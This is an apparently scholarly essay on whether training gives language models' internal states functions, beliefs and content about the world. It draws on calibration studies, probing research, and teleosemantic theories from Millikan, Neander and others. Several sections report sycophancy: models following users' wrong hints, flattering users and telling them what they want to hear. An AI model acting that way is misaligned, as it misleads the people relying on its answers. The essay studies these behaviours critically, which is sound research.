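Soubki and colleagues call the sycophancy a hitchhiker because the reward did not explicitly target it. But a trait can cause success without being an explicit target. If hints are right 90% of the time, a model that is poor at arithmetic will earn more reward by following them. Training then plausibly selected for following hints, because doing so led to right answers, and following *wrong* hints was a by-product. The paper's opening example has the same problem. Soubki and colleagues treat the very long tails of male widowbirds as merely correlated with fitness, but they also report an experiment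 in which males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully. Their fox example is better, because Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

If following hints was selected for, the model has a disposition whose function is to get answers right by using hints. When bad hints lead to wrong answers, the disposition fails to perform that function, as healthy eyes fail in bad light. If the disposition had merely come along with something else that was selected for, it would have no such function and its results would be side effects, though the covariance could be the same in both cases.

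Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while they trained it on mathematical word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. From 32,768 features at layer 12, they chose the five whose activity correlated most positively with reward, the five whose activity correlated most negatively, and five controls with almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, while the controls ended near where they began. Most of this change happened by the third to fifth update, although the model's answers continued to improve. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

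This does not show that training gave the 15 features functions. The researchers changed weights only after layer 12, which made the transmission term zero. Any given text therefore activated the features exactly as before, and they became more or less active only because the model now wrote different text. Similarly, a person who moves to a city with more dogs will think about dogs more often, but what those thoughts are for will not change. A feature that is more common after training may have helped earn rewards, or may simply occur in the kind of text that earned them.

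### Is selection over in the first 1% of training?

If training does select features, it may do so very early. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at seven snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000. They treated features from successive snapshots as the same if their activity on the same text was similar enough. They called a feature a persistent carrier if it remained stable in at least four of the six later snapshots, and found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

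The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By then, 37 of the smaller model's 51 carriers and 29 of the larger model's 49 already existed. In the smaller model, 43% of the features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the least. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the training text acts as a selector, because features that respond in many contexts receive more of the gradient. On their account, selection largely settles this group of features in the first 1% of training, and the rest of training adjusts how they affect the model's predictions.

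The carriers seem to matter. Removing all 51 together from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90. Removing 49 broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow ones had almost no effect. In the larger model, however, the narrow features mattered more than the broad, less persistent ones. In the smaller model, nearly all of the carriers' effect came from 19 that the researchers found hard to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and connectives such as "however", made no measurable difference.

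The evidence that selection produced the carriers is also indirect. About a third of them were already weakly active before training, so training may have amplified some accidents of the starting weights. Broad features may be easier to match from one snapshot to the next, which would make them look more durable. Activity at step 1,000 helped predict which features would become carriers, but only four of the 37 best candidates in the smaller model did.

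For a theory of functions, the timing of the features' effects matters more. Stecher and colleagues use "function" for the pattern of text that activates a feature, and that pattern settles early. But a feature's direction, which determines how it influences the rest of the network, was close to random at step 1,000 and took shape over the rest of training. When the researchers reset the smaller model's carriers to their early directions, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the carriers. At step 1,000 these features were not yet doing most of what later made them useful, so the first 1% of training cannot have settled their selected-effect functions, even if it settled what they respond to.

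Other networks may not settle even that so early. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked a much smaller model over about 50,000 training steps, measuring how its attention heads, which draw on earlier text, helped or hindered different predictions. At step 900 the model treated different kinds of token in much the same way. Most of the specialization appeared between then and step 9,000, and the circuit that continues repeated phrases was still forming after that. The paper compares training to the growth of an embryo, not to evolution. An embryo's heart has a function before it has pumped any blood, because of what earlier hearts did. A network that starts from random weights has no such ancestors, so any selected-effect functions its parts have must come from the training itself.

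## Is accurate expectation the function of a trained language model?

If training gives functions to a network's parts, it presumably gives one to the whole network too. For a language model that has only been pretrained, the obvious candidate is accurate expectation, because pretraining changes the weights according to how well the model predicts, though what it predicts is text rather than events. Most people use models that have been trained further, with rewards for answers that people like or that a grader marks as correct. This later training can make a model more useful but its expectations less accurate.

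### Custom for text

Like Hume's custom, pretraining turns past regularities into expectations without any argument that the regularities will continue. After many passages in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a high probability the next time. Repetition affects the model's expectations, as it does ours. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they add that recurring regularities, such as grammar, do not lead to unavoidable errors of this kind.

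However, the model's expectations are about what people write, which includes novels, jokes and mistakes. If a popular misconception usually follows certain words, the model lowers its loss by predicting the misconception. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth, only to find plausible continuations of a text.

A model in pretraining also never acts on what it expects. A child who expects a flame to be cool gets burned, but a model's bad prediction only leads to a change in its weights. Hume thought we needed custom to fit means to ends, and a model in pretraining has no obvious ends. In one respect this makes it a purer case of selection for accuracy than any animal, because only inaccuracy counts against its predictions. The small animal that fled at every rustle did well even though most of its alarms were false, because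 fleeing protected it from predators.

### Why accurate probabilities lower the loss

Suppose that only two words can follow a certain phrase, and that the first follows it 70% of the time. If the model gives the first word a probability of *q*, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average loss is about 0.61 when *q* is 70%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 0.76 when it is 90%. The overconfident model, with *q* at 90%, has a slightly lower loss when the first word appears, but a much higher loss the other 30% of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so the average loss is lowest when *q* is 70%.

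A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) relate calibration to the training loss. A model that is right about only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would help. They also conjecture that pretraining finds these improvements when they are easy to learn, and they are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

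To test this, they sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the most common answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even the small ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident in mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. This fits the conjecture, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

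Surprisingly, training on text leads to good calibration about correct answers, probably because people who write answers to trivia questions mostly get them right. Each prompt also began with five example questions and answers, which presumably made another correct answer the most plausible continuation.

A well-calibrated model can still produce many false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. That expectation is as accurate as its information allows, but any date the model then produces will almost certainly be wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but as Kalai and colleagues note, it would predict text very badly. Producing only true statements therefore can't be part of the function that pretraining gives a model.

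### Why guessing pays

Later training is supposed to turn a predictor of text into a helpful assistant that does not make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, and guessing remains the better choice however small the chance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

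OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a set of hard factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a point deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

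Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If *t* is 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores −7 on average, and a model benefits from answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Their argument is mainly about tests, which need not affect training. But developers want their models to do well on these tests, and reinforcement learning often uses right-or-wrong rewards too. Suppose one of two possible answers has a 70% chance of being correct and the other 30%. If the model gives the first answer with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). This is 0.58 when *q* is 70%, 0.66 when it is 90% and 0.70 when it is 100%. The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the likelier answer, whereas the pretraining loss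 was lowest when *q* was 70%.

That is a sensible way to choose an answer, but *q* now shows how firmly the model has settled on an answer and is no longer a forecast. This may be why some models look overconfident after this kind of training.

### Training on preferences

Other methods reward answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, and each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a single pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between them becomes. If only 70% of raters preferred the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap, but that gap would depend on the share of raters who preferred the answer, not on the chance that it was true.

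Training may reward answers that are not accurate. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a network that predicts their ratings. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier research found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with versions that had gone through later training, using about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 95%. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The table shows each figure before and after the additional training.

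| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, so part of the rise in calibration error comes from worse answers rather than greater confidence. In a separate test of the chat format's effect, Huang and colleagues gave the later-trained versions of three models the same plain prompts as the base models. This removed about half of the increase in confident errors in one model, two-thirds in another and 85% in the third. They attribute most of the increase to changes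 in the weights, but in two of the three models the format accounts for more of it than the weights do. Even with plain prompts, confident errors were 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

The effect on calibration depends on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should harm calibration less than DPO or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, with identical data, supervised fine-tuning led to good calibration in Qwen3-4B, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Both models are fairly small, but OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was also well calibrated before reinforcement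 learning and less so afterwards.

Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines three such methods, which reduced calibration error but made the models worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Similarly, someone who is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, but her stated confidence doesn't show which of her answers to trust. Adding a stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning improved both measures. Later training therefore need not make a model's expectations less accurate if it rewards accuracy.

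### Four conditions for belief

An accurate probability for the next word is not obviously a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside a model for a state that marks statements as true or false. They think such a state is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
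- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, covers logical combinations of statements, and stays the same when someone rephrases a statement.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as we rely on a belief, in working out what to write.

Researchers often look for such a state with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict something from a network's activations. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with impressive accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently relied on a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. This is a failure of coherence as well as accuracy,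 because anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France should also reject the negation.

More recent evidence also casts doubt on coherence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user provides it. The answer is the same in both cases, so a coherent believer should be equally confident. But an internal state might be steadier than the models' measured confidence.

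On uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences. Research from 2025 on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is more encouraging, since Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. This shows that the model shares concepts across languages, but not that it has a single way of marking statements as true.

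The evidence for use is better. The same research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions by combining facts it stores separately. But use is hard to test for in general because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write very different things.

These results do not show that language models have a single state that meets all four conditions. Many philosophers would also require beliefs to help guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss evidence that models have stable dispositions to act, which they consider suggestive but inconclusive.

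### Can a state trained for approval be a belief?

Some critics say that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Tracking the truth may help a model to predict text, as it sometimes helped our ancestors to reproduce.

Later training raises a different objection. In a 2024 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein described models as trained first to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". If a state exists because people liked the answers it led to, its function may be to please people rather than to be accurate, which would make it more like flattery than belief.

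But a courtier who aims to please the king still has beliefs, and needs accurate ones about what the king already thinks. Later training also starts from pretrained weights, and it may change the model's outputs more than the internal states they depend on. The objection is strongest if training for pleasing answers replaces those states altogether.

When Huang and colleagues' models made confident errors, probes found no sign that the inner layers had kept the right answer. This is some evidence that these errors were not flattery, where a model represents the right answer but gives one that people would prefer. The correct answer was just as hard to find in the base model's rare confident errors, so later training may have added certainty without removing knowledge. But the questions were about trivia, where people have little reason to prefer one answer to another. The sycophantic models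 that followed users' wrong hints might still have kept the right answer in their inner layers.

### Usually right, but trained to please

Suppose a model has beliefs that are usually true, but its training rewarded it for pleasing people. A reliabilist would count these beliefs as justified if the process that forms them is reliable enough, whatever the training rewarded. But the model may be much less reliable when the truth is unwelcome. As an invented example, suppose it answers 1,000 questions. The user has no opinion on 900 of them, and the model gets 95% of those right. The user has a false opinion on the other 100, and the model gets 30% of those right. Overall, it gets 88.5% right. A reliabilist who treats answering questions as one process may call all the model's beliefs justified, while one who treats answering users with false opinions as a separate process will not. How to choose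 between these descriptions is the generality problem, and it would matter to anyone who used this model.

A proper functionalist would ask why the process persisted through training. If it persisted only because its answers pleased people, the beliefs it forms lack warrant even when they are true, like the sick person's confidence of recovery. But if people liked the answers because they were correct, then their correctness helps explain why training kept the process, and on a theory like Graham's the process can have the function of reliably forming true beliefs. The description "trained to please" fits both cases.

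The answer probably depends on the subject. Raters can check a sum or the capital of France, so a model has to be right about these to please them. They can't easily check a forecast about the economy in 2050, and someone who asks whether her novel is any good may prefer praise. If the model believes that her novel is excellent, and would have believed this however bad it was, a proper functionalist should deny that the belief has warrant even if the novel is excellent. A reliabilist can agree only if the model's opinions of its users' novels count as the product of a separate process and most of those novels are worse than the model believes.

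## Do a language model's internal states represent the world or only text?

When a language model reads "She moved to the French capital, where she", some pattern in its activations probably indicates that the passage is about Paris. Training may have kept this pattern because it tracks the city, the word "Paris" and its synonyms, or which other words tend to appear nearby. The best argument that such states are about the world relies on the fact that people reward accurate answers during fine-tuning. But people can only reward what they believe to be accurate, so this training is also consistent with the states being about human beliefs.

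### Text as the nearer thing

A language model raises the same problem of distance as the chair and the light it reflects, with text in place of the light. A model that has only read text has contact with Paris only through words, and the causal chain from the city to those words is longer than the one from the chair to the light. The city affects people, who form beliefs about it and write some of them down, and the model reads what they wrote. People may be wrong about Paris, and may also write things they don't believe, as novelists do.

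The word itself is the easiest candidate to exclude. If the pattern is active for "the City of Light" but not for "Paris Hilton", it isn't just tracking the word "Paris". The other candidates are harder to separate, because the facts about a city, people's beliefs about it and what they write about it usually agree.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a case in which what most texts say no longer matches the world. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". The table adds a later stage, when the news has spread but old texts still outnumber new ones.

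| If the model's state means | Before the move | After the move, before the news spreads | After the news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | True | False | False |
| Most people believe that Warsaw is the capital | True | True | False |
| Most texts that name the capital name Warsaw | True | True | True |

Several writers think that a language model's internal states represent only text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn patterns in human language about the world rather than patterns in the world itself. On this view, a model can compare a sentence only with other sentences, while people can compare it with the situation it describes.

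Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make the same point with a well-known thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut, so the reply seems to have only the meaning that the castaway reads into it.

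### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to show that language models can do better than the octopus seems to. Their title refers to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up symbol after symbol without ever learning what any of them was about. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but relating these lists to one another doesn't seem to explain what they are about any more than relating symbols does.

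They distinguish five things that researchers have called "grounding". A state may be connected to sensory states, to other words, to a database, or to an understanding that two speakers share. These four connections only lead from one representation to another. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about, and they argue that a model's state has it if the state meets two conditions:

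1. it carries information about something in the world, through some chain of causes;
2. it has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

For the information condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write as they do partly because of how the world is. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from what others have said or written, yet our thoughts are still about uranium itself. A language model also gets its information through testimony, although unlike us it depends on testimony for everything.

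One difficulty, according to Williams, is that people often use the word "coconut" when no coconut is nearby, or when talking about the past or a story, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is present. This matters less for general facts. If many people write that coconuts grow on palms, that is some evidence that they do. But it is not a guarantee, so Dretske's strict definition of information would still exclude most of what a model reads.

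### Rewarding accuracy

The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call token prediction the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

Their clearest example is direct preference optimization with judges who always prefer the answer with fewer falsehoods. Training preserves some internal states because they carry information about the facts, which helps the model give the preferred answers. A state preserved for this reason has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents when it gets the facts wrong. The model does not have to be very accurate for its states to have this function, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

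The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. He argued that pretraining is responsible for most of what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since some very simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning gives a new function to a particular state, such as the Paris pattern, that the network already has and that fine-tuning may hardly change. Fine-tuning could do so by maintaining the pattern, but only if losing it would have reduced the model's rewards.

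The theory also has the odd consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in what their internal states represent. Suppose one model has been pretrained and fine-tuned, while another has only been pretrained but by coincidence has the same weights. The two would respond in the same way to any question. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that states which owe their content to fine-tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second. Anyone who thinks an accidental double's heart has no function should probably agree. But then nobody could find out what the Paris pattern represents by examining the model without knowing how it was trained.

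### The world, or the raters' beliefs?

Real judges compare an answer with what they believe, perhaps after looking something up, because they cannot compare it directly with the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. In the table above, fine-tuning would move a model up one row but not two. The paper adds that a model may be able to understand the world without having states directed at it.

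Raters' mistakes make this a serious rival. Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 factual questions and are wrong about 50. A model that always gave the true answer would get approval 950 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would get it 1,000 times. Training therefore favours matching the raters when they are wrong.

But a model can benefit from the raters' mistakes only if it can predict them. If one rater thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and another thinks it is Melbourne, while most know it is Canberra, the model will usually do best to answer "Canberra". If most raters make the same mistake, however, training will reward the model for repeating it. The argument for human beliefs is therefore strongest for popular misconceptions and weakest for matters on which people make only occasional mistakes that differ from person to person.

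The raters' beliefs come between the facts and the reward, but this also doesn't settle what the model represents. Light comes between us and a chair, but few people conclude that we see only light. If being an intermediate step were enough to make something the content of a state, no state could represent anything further back in the causal chain.

### Is the connection borrowed?

Cojocariu makes a more general objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023). When a frog snaps at a fly, the fly that reflects light into its eyes is also the one that feeds it, and the frog itself goes hungry if its brain state is wrong. In fine-tuning, a model produces text and a person who knows something about the world approves or disapproves of it, so the model's connection to the world comes from the rater. Cojocariu thinks that teleosemantics was plausible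 for frogs and bees because they were already in contact with the things that mattered to them, and that it cannot supply such contact where there is none.

Borrowing is probably not the whole problem. The rat learned to press a lever when a light was on because an experimenter had made the light matter, yet on Dretske's theory the rat's state still had the function of indicating the light. Similarly, a dog that sniffs out explosives for treats has no interest of its own in explosives, but its state can be about them.

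The rat, however, could see the light, and the dog can smell the explosives. Cojocariu's better point is that a language model lacks this sort of contact with the world. The frog's detector stops firing if someone removes the fly, but a model's states stay the same when the world changes and nobody has written about it yet. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon adapts to life there, and "outside" comes to suggest a deadly vacuum, but the model still produces advice to step outside for fresh air.

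In the Mars example, the model would be badly out of date, but its states could still be about more than text. Someone who has been out of touch for years may have false beliefs about Poland's capital, but they are still beliefs about Poland. On a historical theory, the model's states on Mars keep the content they acquired on Earth. If they were about what is safe for people to do, the model's advice comes from a mistake about Mars, but if they were about what people on Earth write, they contain no mistake. Both descriptions fit the model's behavior, so the example doesn't help us choose between them.

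Cojocariu's own view is that organisms achieve grounding through experience, before they have any language. Someone who accepts this will deny that any kind of training on text could be enough, but this view is a different theory of content, not an objection from within teleosemantics.

Adding cameras does not solve the problem by itself. In an early version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from brain implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. Recordings would then replace text as the proximal item, and the model would have no more direct access to coconuts than before. They also doubt that a real model trained only to match pictures with captions has states about what the pictures show. Training that depends on what happens in the world makes more difference. In a 2026 blog post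 about their paper, they mention robot systems of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. When such a robot learns to pick up a cup, the cup affects both the camera image and whether the movement succeeds, much as the fly both appears to the frog and feeds it.

### Can prediction alone be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes give a state content about the world without fine-tuning. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can usually predict text with fewer resources by representing the situation behind it than by memorizing descriptions. Training should therefore favour states that track whatever produced the text.

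They rely mainly on a model trained to predict moves in transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model was given no description of the board, but researchers found patterns in its activations that matched the contents of each square, and changing these patterns changed the moves it predicted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models also learned the layout of the board from sequences of moves, with up to 99% accuracy.

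The Othello results are good evidence that models do more than count which moves tend to follow which, but weaker evidence that they represent the world beyond the text. In Othello, the moves so far determine exactly what is on the board, so every fact about the board is also a complicated fact about the transcript. A model's internal state therefore can't be right about one and wrong about the other, which makes Othello a poor test of whether the state represents the board or only the transcript.

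Paris is a better test, because text about it can be wrong. But here the argument from hidden causes may support the conclusion that a model represents writers' beliefs and purposes rather than the city. Those are closer causes of the text than the city is, and a model needs to take account of them to predict novels, lies and school essays. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think that pretraining provides content about the world only in limited domains, and that games are unusually favourable because they have fixed rules.

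They also suggest that a model can briefly acquire such content from its prompt. Given the names and numerical codes of a few colours, a large model can often give the code for another colour, and its success depends on what the colours are like. But the weights do not change, and whatever the model has picked up is gone when it finishes its reply. A selected-effect function requires that an earlier success explain why the relevant pattern has been kept, which is hard to claim here.

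### A match that helps the model succeed

Researchers often cite a match in structure as evidence that language models represent the world. For example, the activations for words like "violet" and "turquoise" are similar or different in roughly the way the colours are. Other studies have found that activations for events line up in the order the events happened. Williams treats such a match as a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and the ground.

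Such matches are easy to find. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in colour. These differences might happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to them. A pattern that does affect behaviour may also match something irrelevant. The distances between the possible states of a frog's brain could happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would explain nothing about how the frog catches flies.

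A correspondence therefore counts, in Williams's view, only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its task. Some evidence of sensitivity comes from adding a vector to a model's activations, which can often change an answer like "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector also works for other countries. It is harder to show that the match explains success, because word use mirrors the world too. For example, people tend to use the names of similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", in similar sentences. A model may succeed because its states match how people use these words, and the match with the colours themselves may be only a side effect.

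What counts as success depends on the task, which for Williams depends on what training stabilized. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of producing likely continuations, so if Poland changed its capital, "Warsaw" would still be a success for as long as people kept writing it. According to Williams, fine-tuning with human feedback selects against false answers because they are false, so for a fine-tuned model "Warsaw" would be a failure. On the conference paper's account, "Warsaw" would presumably still be a success for the fine-tuned model until the raters learned of the change, because they would keep approving of it until then.

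A model whose task involves only text might still succeed because its internal states correspond to the world. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a state that corresponds to the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, or it might rely on word statistics throughout. Williams proposes to distinguish these possibilities by altering activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This test is possible because the word statistics don't always match the real capitals. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos", the former capital, than with "Abuja".

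The proposal improves on finding a match, but it cannot by itself settle what a fine-tuned model's states represent, because someone first has to decide whether to score the model by the facts or by what raters believe.

### Two procedures for the Paris pattern

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on both Millikan and Neander, and remark in a footnote that worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable if we want to know whether a model's states have any content about the world, but it is less helpful for finding out which content the Paris pattern has, and Millikan's theory assigns it a different content than Neander's does.

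Millikan starts with the consumer of a representation, here presumably the later layers of the network, which use the pattern to predict the next token. Pretraining kept these layers in their present form because they gave a high probability to the tokens that came next. When the Paris pattern was active, they raised the probability of words like "Seine" and "Louvre", which lowered the loss if the passage continued as passages about Paris do and raised it if not. So the pattern means, roughly, that the text will continue like a text about Paris. The city helps explain why such texts mention the Seine, but the predictions would have been just as successful if everyone who wrote about Paris had been wrong in the same way.

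Neander starts with the producer, the earlier layers that form the pattern, and asks what training favoured them for responding to. On her theory, this must be something that can cause the pattern. That rules out the rest of the passage, and with it Millikan's answer, because the model forms the pattern from earlier tokens only. The words already on the page do cause the pattern, but responding to them may have been a means of responding to an earlier cause, as responding to light was a means of responding to red things. The obvious candidate is a writer who has Paris in mind. Such a writer causes both the earlier words and the later ones, which is why the earlier words helped predict the later ones. On this application of her theory, the pattern means that someone is writing about Paris.

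The existence of Paris seems to add little to the explanation of why pretraining kept a model's Paris pattern, beyond the fact that people write about the city. A model presumably also has a pattern for Atlantis, which helps it predict text in the same way even though there is no Atlantis for it to respond to.

Fine-tuning for accuracy widens the disagreement between Millikan's and Neander's theories. Suppose a user asks which city the Louvre is in, and the model answers "Paris". The later layers now have the function of producing answers that raters approve, and a rater approves this one because the Louvre is in Paris and the rater knows it. Millikan's procedure can therefore connect the pattern to the city or to what raters believe about the city. On Neander's theory, the pattern responds to the same kind of thing as before, but the person with Paris in mind is now a user instead of the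 writer of a passage.

Neander and Millikan did not design their theories for language models. It is debatable whether reading a prompt is enough like seeing a tomato for Neander's theory to apply. Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer of each representation, but every layer of a network both receives activations and passes them on, so any layer could count as either. If we counted only the last layer as a consumer, almost every internal state would have content about tokens.

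The answers do show that "the world or only text" is too simple a choice. People who write or ask questions are part of the world, so on Neander's theory even a pretrained model would represent something outside its text. But a state that means someone is writing about Paris marks a topic and doesn't represent what Paris is like, so it can't be an accurate or inaccurate belief about the city.

### Loss, approval and revenue

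The haemoglobin in Neander's antelopes seemed to have every effect in a chain that ended with more offspring as its function. The Paris pattern may have a similar chain of effects. It lowers the loss, which makes the model's answers better. Raters approve of the answers, customers pay for them, and the company keeps the model in service. We might wonder whether making money is also one of the pattern's functions.

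Revenue usually does not select for the Paris pattern in particular, because customers' payments do not affect the gradient. Payments may determine which of a company's models survives, but the useless parts of that model survive along with the useful ones. Papineau's notion of a specific function would also exclude revenue from the pattern's function, because the pattern has not failed if the model names the right city and the company still goes bankrupt.

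If a company trains its models on signs of customer satisfaction, such as favourable ratings from users, then what users want to hear becomes another candidate for a state's content, alongside the facts, the raters' beliefs and the statistics of text. For example, a user who has already booked a hotel in Paris may prefer to hear that the area is charming, not that it is noisy. If training keeps a state because it leads to answers like the one she prefers, the state succeeds because it matches what she would like to be true. The approval and the revenue are effects of the state rather than conditions it has to match, so they are not candidates.

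In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant compares language models to scientific models. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers have constructed, and do not directly represent the world. This account fits fine-tuning well, since companies decide what sort of answer is appropriate. But it concerns what people use the whole model to represent, so individual states inside the model might still have other contents.

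In listing these candidates, we also assume that we already have a word for the right one. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or entirely "alien", because its training and standards of success are so unlike ours. The pattern we call the Paris pattern might track places that people associate with both fashion and revolution, if that helped with prediction. The pattern would then represent that kind of place, and Paris would be the clearest example.

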